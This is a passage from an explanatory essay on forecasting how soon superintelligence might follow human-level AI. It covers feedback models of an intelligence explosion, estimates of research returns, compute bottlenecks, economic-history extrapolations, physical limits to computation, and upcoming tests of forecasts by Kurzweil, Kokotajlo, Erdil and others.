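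Chalmers's version also suggests that some consequences will be easier to foresee than others. He finds it more plausible that scientific ability would rise along with the ability to design AI than that happiness would, so a forecaster who expects very capable AI has better grounds for predicting faster scientific progress than greater happiness.

### When the two dates move together

If superintelligence follows human-level AI quickly, its date is almost as easy to forecast. Suppose a forecaster's typical error for human-level AI is ten years and the typical error for the gap that follows is two years. If the errors are independent, they combine like this:

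$$\sqrt{10^2+2^2} \approx 10.2$$

The typical error for the later date is only about two months larger than for the earlier one. But if the gap is uncertain by ten years, the typical error rises to about 14 years. How much less reliable the later forecast is therefore depends on how well forecasters can estimate the gap.

Some have argued that the gap between human-level AI and far more capable AI will be very short. Chalmers quotes a 1996 argument by Yudkowsky that assumes computing speed doubles after every two years of work, as the workers experience them. Human-level machines would take two years to double their speed, one year to double it again, then six months, and so on, finishing in four years. Physical limits would stop the process before speeds became infinite, and the machines might need new factories that they could not build any faster. But anyone who accepts even a weaker version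 of this argument should expect far more capable AI to arrive soon after human-level AI.

The AI Futures Project now holds such a view. It thinks AI that beats top experts at virtually all mental tasks could arrive in the same year as a superhuman AI researcher. If its date for the AI researcher turns out ten years too early, its date for the later step almost certainly will too. Kurzweil's dates are less closely linked, because he put 16 years between them and calculated the later one separately.

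If superintelligence came soon after human-level AI, its date would be easier to forecast, but its effects would not. Vinge expected the change to be faster than any earlier technical revolution, and he could offer only analogies for what would happen a month or two afterwards. A short gap would also give people fewer chances to correct a bad forecast.

### Why Kurzweil looks past 2045

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil compares the singularity to a black hole. Nobody can see past a black hole's event horizon, but physicists can still work out a good deal about what lies inside. He argues that people today can likewise draw useful conclusions about the world after 2045.

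Kurzweil's comparison with black holes works for some of his forecasts but not for most of them. Physicists can reason about the inside of a black hole because they have tested their theory of gravity thoroughly outside one. Nobody has a comparable theory of what superintelligent minds will want or how they will treat people. Kurzweil expects people to merge with AI, which would make those minds less alien, but that forecast is also in doubt, so it cannot support the others.

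Kurzweil also relies on smooth curves of technological change. Yudkowsky pointed out on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog (2007) that extending today's Moore's law past smarter-than-human AI, for example to describe 2099, contradicts the strong form of Good's intelligence explosion. Human engineers produced the old trend, so if much faster minds take over their work, the pace should change, and the old curve will probably underestimate progress.

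Chalmers expects physical laws to limit both speed and intelligence, although he doubts that human thought is anywhere near those limits. The end point of AI development could therefore be easier to describe than the middle. Similarly, long before computers played chess well, anyone could have known that perfect play was the upper limit for any program, but not how strong programs would be in 2005 or which methods they would use. We can use a physical limit to rule out some abilities for any superintelligence, whatever its goals, but not to predict when AI will get close to that limit or whether anyone will want it to.

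## How forecasts of progress beyond human level are built and tested

Most recent forecasts of what follows human-level AI use an equation to model I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research that improves AI. The outcome depends mainly on the returns to research, *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Other forecasts extrapolate from the history of the world economy or calculate the limits set by physics.

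### The feedback equation

Suppose that AI does all the research and the amount of hardware stays fixed. When software efficiency doubles, the same hardware can run twice as many AI researchers. But the next doubling also takes more work, by a factor of $2^{1/r}$. The time each doubling takes, $T$, therefore changes like this:

$$\frac{T_{n+1}}{T_n} = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{\,1/r-1}$$

If *r* is 1, the extra researchers exactly make up for the extra work. If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and if it is below 1, each takes more. The table shows how long ten doublings (a thousandfold improvement) take if the first takes a year.

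| *r* | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Ten doublings, basic equation | Ten doublings, milder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 years | 6.5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 years | 8.6 years |
| 1 | 1 | 10 years | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 24.6 years | 12.8 years |

Davidson and Houlden (2025) use the milder version in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*. Doubling the number of AI researchers does not double the pace of progress, because researchers duplicate one another's work and have to share the same computers for experiments. To account for this, their typical settings multiply the exponent in the equation by 0.3. Progress still speeds up only if *r* is above 1, but it speeds up or slows down more gradually.

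The speed of the first doubling then matters more than *r*. Davidson and Houlden estimate that AI able to fully automate AI research would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as it has recently been, with a median of 8. They assume that software has been doubling every three months. At eight times that pace, ten doublings take a little over three months if *r* is 1.2 and just under five months if it is 0.8. At twice the recent pace, the same ten doublings take 13 and 19 months respectively. So even if each doubling takes longer than the last, software could improve a thousandfold in less than half a year, which is equivalent to about three years of AI progress at the recent rate.

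The estimate of the initial speed-up is mostly informed guesswork. Five AI researchers gave answers equivalent to a speed-up of about 10 times when asked for the total, but 28 times when asked about each source separately. With all the uncertainties included, Davidson and Houlden put the chance of more than three years of AI progress in under a year at about 60%, and of more than ten years at about 20%.

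### What happens before infinity

With a constant *r* above 1, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. In the basic equation, software becomes infinitely efficient after 3.4 years if *r* is 2 and after 9.2 years if it is 1.2. Nobody expects this to happen, so forecasters have to ask what stops it and when.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) considers how long each cycle of designing, training and deploying a better AI takes. With no minimum cycle time, the twentieth doubling would take only twelve hours if *r* is 2. If every cycle takes at least some fixed time, growth can't reach infinity at a finite date, however large an improvement each new AI brings. For example, if each new AI takes at least a month and brings one doubling, progress accelerates for about seven doublings and then settles into one doubling a month.

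Growth can also be faster than any exponential without ever becoming infinite. Ord gives the example of an ability $A$ that grows according to

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A\ln A$$

The equations forecasters normally use raise $A$ to a power, which leaves this possibility out. A forecaster with good reasons to expect accelerating progress therefore still needs a separate argument for a date at which it becomes infinite. In August the AI Futures Project changed its own model to include training time, and Lifland and colleagues report that this made very fast progress less likely.

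Software also has limits. Davidson and Houlden estimate that it could improve by another 6 to 16 powers of ten after AI automates AI research, and they reduce *r* steadily until it reaches zero at the limit. If *r* starts at 1.2 and the limit is ten powers of ten away, *r* falls to 1 after a sixth of those powers of ten, when software is about 50 times better. Progress would then stop accelerating.

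They reach that range by comparing AI with people. A human brain does about 10²⁴ operations in a lifetime of learning, and they assume that training the first AI able to automate research will take about 10²⁸. AI training would therefore have to become more efficient by a factor of about 10⁴ to match human learning. They then add further gains from ways a person could learn more efficiently, such as by spending less time on irrelevant material. They admit that this second part depends on a great deal of guesswork, and no experiment has come close to the limit.

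### Estimates of the returns to research

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, showed that research needs more and more people to keep up the same rate of progress. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. This doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, though people often cite it as evidence against one. The number of researchers doubled about four times over that period while the number of transistors doubled more than 20 times, so *r*, the number of times output doubles for each doubling of research effort, was about 5 for chips. People did the research, and better chips don't produce more people, so progress in chips did not explode. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues' figures imply an *r* of only about 0.3.

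The best data for AI software come from computer vision, where Epoch AI found that training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers. Davidson and Houlden start from this figure, as Davidson and Daniel Eth had in an earlier paper, and adjust it five times:

| Step | *r* |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
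| AI also improves after pretraining | 4 |
| Computing for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to design for | 1.7 |
| Ideas get harder to find before AI automates research | 1.2 |

The final figure is close to the original only because large upward and downward adjustments nearly cancel. Accepting only the upward adjustments would give 4, and accepting only the downward ones would give about 0.4. Davidson and Houlden's own range is 0.4 to 3.6. Some of the adjustments are based on little evidence. For the first, which converts better AI into an equivalent number of extra copies, Davidson and Houlden chose a value of 2, between estimates of 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity.

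In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimated *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers to measure research effort. All three central estimates were above 1, but the ranges also included values below 1. Paper counts are also a poor measure of effort because ideas spread between fields. For example, language models use residual connections, a technique that draws heavily on work in computer vision.

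They then used data on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Software efficiency grew at a continuous rate of about 1.1 a year (a threefold annual increase), computing at 1.3 and staff at 0.85. If computing accounts for two-thirds of research input and staff for one-third, total input grew at about 1.15. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an *r* of about 0.96, before adjusting for the possibility that computing stops growing.

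Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that such models treat a better AI as more copies of a worse one. This would mean that enough first-year students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore estimates separate returns for capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, which is how much of that work a given amount of computing can do. An intelligence explosion needs returns above 1 on both.

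Research tasks depend on one another. In Tadepalli's model, if AI can do half of all research tasks, even unlimited AI labour makes total research output only about six times as large, because people still have to do the other half. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, output can grow to about 370 times its original size. But being able to do more tasks helps little unless AI also becomes more efficient, because the same computers have to cover more tasks.

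Tadepalli estimates the returns at 3.45 for capability (95% range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (95% range 0.45 to 2.52). An intelligence explosion occurs in 49% of all the simulations, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, so measuring it better would narrow the forecast more than anything else. The 49% figure doesn't account for any limit that the computing power needed for experiments could place on progress.

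### Can AI research do without more computers?

AI researchers have to run experiments to find out which of their ideas work. If the number of researchers grows a thousandfold and the number of computers stays the same, each researcher gets a thousandth as much computing power as before. Forecasters disagree about how much this would slow them down.

Davidson and Houlden cut *r* by a quarter to allow for it, from 4 to 3. They argue that the most useful experiments are about as large as the training runs of the best models. Because those runs have grown along with the supply of computing, companies have never been able to run many more experiments of that size, yet progress has been fast. Ho and Whitfill would instead divide *r* by three. They estimate that AI companies spend about two-thirds of their research money on computing. In a competitive market, this suggests that adding 1% more researchers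 without more computing increases research by only a third of a per cent. Using their correction in Davidson and Houlden's calculation, with the other steps unchanged, lowers the final *r* from 1.2 to about 0.5.

Both calculations assume that extra labour always helps to some degree. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tested this assumption in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* If AI researchers can make up for missing experiments by choosing better ones or learning more from small ones, the loop can continue on fixed hardware. If progress needs both labour and computing, fixed hardware will eventually hold it back whatever *r* is. In their main model, labour could replace computing fairly easily. But they warn that computing could still limit progress if it depends on experiments as large as the biggest training runs. They also had little data on what companies spend on research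 computing and wages.

The bottleneck already matters when interpreting reports of faster programming. In a July note, METR (2026) guessed that AI would have to make Anthropic's researchers about 3.5 times as productive to double the overall pace of research. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computers, which then account for part of the faster progress. METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli estimates less than half after accounting for the extra research computing.

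The arithmetic is easy to check with a formula that Tadepalli takes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

$$\text{software progress} \propto (\text{labour})^{0.55}(\text{computing})^{0.45}$$

Doubling the pace of progress takes 3.5 times as much labour if computing stays fixed, but only twice as much if research computing also doubles. So if the company was also buying computers, the same acceleration is weaker evidence for a feedback loop that can run on fixed hardware.

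### Forecasts from economic history

Economic growth once had its own feedback loop, in which more people had more ideas, and the resulting technology could feed more people. The economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that over the past million years, the population's percentage growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size. As Ord explains, this kind of growth follows a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a definite date.

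In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman fitted a model of this kind, with random shocks, to estimates of world output over 12,000 years. His median date for infinite output was 2047. The simplest version, without shocks, shows why such dates are fragile. If the growth rate is proportional to output, the time left until output becomes infinite is 1 divided by the current growth rate. The world economy grew at about 5% a year in the 1960s, which puts infinite output 20 years away, in the 1980s. It now grows at about 3%, which puts it 33 years away, around 2059.

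A much older fit, published in *Science* in 1960 by Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, predicted that world population would become infinite on the date in the paper's title, *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. The curve stayed close to the actual population for decades, giving 5.0 billion people for 1990, when there were 5.3 billion. But it gives about 27 billion for 2020, when there were 7.8 billion. Births per woman had been falling since the 1960s, which broke the feedback loop, and no amount of older population data would have revealed that in advance.

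In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson fitted the history of economic output with a series of exponentials. He found three modes of growth, hunting, farming and industry, each roughly a hundred times as fast as the one before. Hanson thought this weakly suggested that a new mode might begin within a century and double the economy in days instead of years. For example, an economy that doubles every 15 years would double about every 55 days if it grew a hundred times as fast. But the pattern comes from only two transitions, and estimates of output in prehistory are very rough.

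These fits are good evidence against assuming that today's growth rate is fixed, because growth has sped up enormously before. They also support the feedback equation's premise that growth accelerates when output can be turned into more researchers. Falling birth rates ended this feedback, but AI might restore it, since a richer economy can build more computers and run more AI researchers on them. But the fits can't show when AI will be able to do the research, and a century of delay would hardly be visible in 12,000 years of data.

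### How long between human-level AI and superintelligence?

Forecasters' answers range from months to decades, partly because they start and finish at different milestones:

| Forecaster | From | To | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Human-level AI in 2029 | Singularity in 2045 | 16 years |
| *AI 2027* | AI that can do an AI company's programming | AI superintelligent in every field | 13 months |
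| Davidson and Houlden | AI that automates AI research | AI three years further on | About 60% likely to be under a year |

Kurzweil's gap between human-level AI and the singularity is the least useful for dating superintelligence, because his singularity also requires people to merge with AI. Davidson and Houlden roughly estimate that *AI 2027* fits ten years of AI progress into 13 months, and their own model gives about a 20% chance of progress faster than that. The AI Futures Project's latest forecast still has a short gap. According to Lifland and colleagues, a simple model of Davidson's also gives a gap of only about a year between human-level AI and superintelligence if the feedback loop can run on software alone.

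*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises a November podcast in which Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Kokotajlo discussed the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil puts the chance at about 20%, and Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but full automation is a different and broader milestone, so that date can't be compared directly with the forecasts for an intelligence explosion.

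Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether better AI can keep improving software by many powers of ten on a fixed stock of computers, with little new data from the outside world. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak to support high confidence. Kokotajlo expects AI to take over the whole research process soon, most likely in 2027, and thinks weaknesses such as needing so much data will then disappear fairly quickly.

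### What the evidence of 2026 can settle

Anthropic's faster progress, which METR estimated at twice the earlier pace, is weaker evidence for Kokotajlo's side than it appears, because progress speeds up when AI takes over part of the research, whatever *r* is. In the equation, an *r* of 0.8 and an *r* of 1.2 differ only in whether progress then keeps accelerating. Testing this would require observing AI do all the research on a fixed amount of hardware, which nobody has yet done.

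AI progress can also speed up without any feedback. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated when reasoning models appeared, with a one-off jump followed by a trend two to three times as fast. AI was doing very little AI research when this acceleration began. Developers had found a new way to train models and were letting them use more computing to answer each question.

Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or steep fall in returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. This is the most direct evidence against Erdil's view, because if computing for experiments were already a tight limit, some sign of it should have appeared by now. But Anthropic's supply of computing was still growing, so the finding doesn't show what would happen without that growth.

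Ho and Whitfill thought an intelligence explosion would look less likely if most software progress came from better data, as it did in Patel and Han's experiments on small models. Their result should lower the odds only a little, since AI can also write, select and clean training data.

The evidence from 2026 makes it much more likely that AI will soon do most AI research. It is much weaker evidence about whether software can then keep improving quickly without more hardware. Kurzweil's 16-year gap looks too long as an estimate of the time to superintelligence, because he calculated it from the falling price of computing, and software has been improving much faster than prices have fallen. The data so far leave a lot of room for disagreement between Erdil and Kokotajlo.

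### What physics allows

Another way to study the distant future is to ask what could exist, without predicting when. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, calls one version of this approach "exploratory engineering". It involves designing something that nobody can yet build, using only well-tested physics and leaving generous margins for error. The design shows that the thing is possible, though better designs may exist.

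Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) gives the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who worked out in 1903 that rockets could reach space. His equation relates a rocket's gain in speed to the speed of its exhaust, $v_e$, and its mass before and after it burns its fuel:

$$\Delta v = v_e \ln\frac{m_0}{m_1}$$

Escaping the Earth takes a speed of about 11.2 kilometres a second. Burning liquid hydrogen and oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres a second, so a rocket must weigh 13 tonnes at launch for every tonne that escapes, ignoring air resistance and the speed lost to gravity while the engines burn. With gunpowder, whose exhaust speed is about 1 kilometre a second, it must weigh 73,000 tonnes. Tsiolkovsky could therefore use his rocket equation to tell which kind of rocket would work, but not to predict that a rocket would first reach space 41 years later.

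Epoch AI also cites Arthur C. Clarke, who described communication satellites about 19 years in advance, and admits that it chose successful examples. Clarke also expected robot explorers all over Mars by about 1983, which shows that foreseeing what is possible is different from predicting when it will happen. In a more ambitious case, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg used an existing design for self-copying space probes to argue that humanity could, within decades, launch a project to colonise the whole reachable universe.

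Epoch AI proposes adding explicit assumptions about AI to this method. A forecaster might assume a billion AI workers as good as the best human experts and estimate how long they would need to develop molecular nanotechnology. If they could do it in a few years, a billion smarter workers could too, so the forecaster doesn't have to predict how a superintelligence thinks. This partly answers Vinge's claim that people can't foresee such a world. The estimate would be a number of years after the AI workers arrive, not a calendar date. Epoch AI knows of only one public attempt, by Damon Binder, who designed a simple solar power system and found that plentiful robot labour could double it within weeks.

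Physical limits are firmer still. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in *Ultimate Physical Limits to Computation* (2000) how fast any computer with energy $E$ could run:

$$\text{operations per second} \leq \frac{2E}{\pi\hbar}$$

Here $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant, which sets the scale of quantum effects. If a computer could use all the energy in a kilogram of matter, Lloyd's limit would be about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, or about 115 doublings above Kurzweil's estimate for a human brain. Computers would take about 150 years to reach it at one doubling every 16 months, and less than ten years at one doubling a month. The limit doesn't depend on the rate of doubling, and practical obstacles would probably stop computers long before they reached it.

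Sandberg examined planet-sized computers in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (1999). A larger machine can do more work, but its parts take longer to communicate. Light needs almost half a second to cross a machine the size of Jupiter, which would feel like more than five days to a mind that thought a million times as fast as a person. A computer that large would therefore behave more like many minds sending each other messages than like one very fast mind. This would be true whatever the computer's goals and whenever it was built.

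### Tests and their dates

Several of the forecasts will soon face events that could count against them:

| Date | Test |
|---|---|
| End of 2027 | Kokotajlo expects superintelligence by then |
| End of 2027 | Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online shop, and robots that fold laundry at about human speed |
| End of 2028 | Intelligence explosion: about 20% from Erdil, more than 50% from Kokotajlo |
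| 2040 | Erdil's median for full automation |
| 2045 | Kurzweil's singularity |
| 2047 | Roodman's median for infinite output |

Erdil's predictions for 2027 are useful but don't separate his view from Kokotajlo's well. If AI became superintelligent that year, it could presumably also win video games, so a success would fit both forecasts. A failure would count against Erdil's forecast, and much more strongly against Kokotajlo's.

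Even the test at the end of 2028 will only partly settle whose view is right. Suppose a reader now trusts Kokotajlo and Erdil equally, and takes Kokotajlo's "more than 50%" to mean 60%. If there is no explosion, the reader's trust in Erdil's view would rise to 67%, because Erdil gave that outcome an 80% chance and Kokotajlo gave it 40%. If there is one, trust in Kokotajlo's view would rise to 75%. A deliberate slowdown would invalidate the test.

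AI companies could test the central assumption sooner than that. Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning researchers different amounts of computing power and measuring how much each improves the software. A second experiment could check whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. A company could start both now and have useful results within a year or two, though only a few companies can afford to repeat the second at full scale. If researchers with a tenth of the computing power made nearly as much progress, Erdil's main objection would be much weaker. If they made only a small fraction as much, a fast intelligence explosion would need far more chips, and chip factories take years to build.
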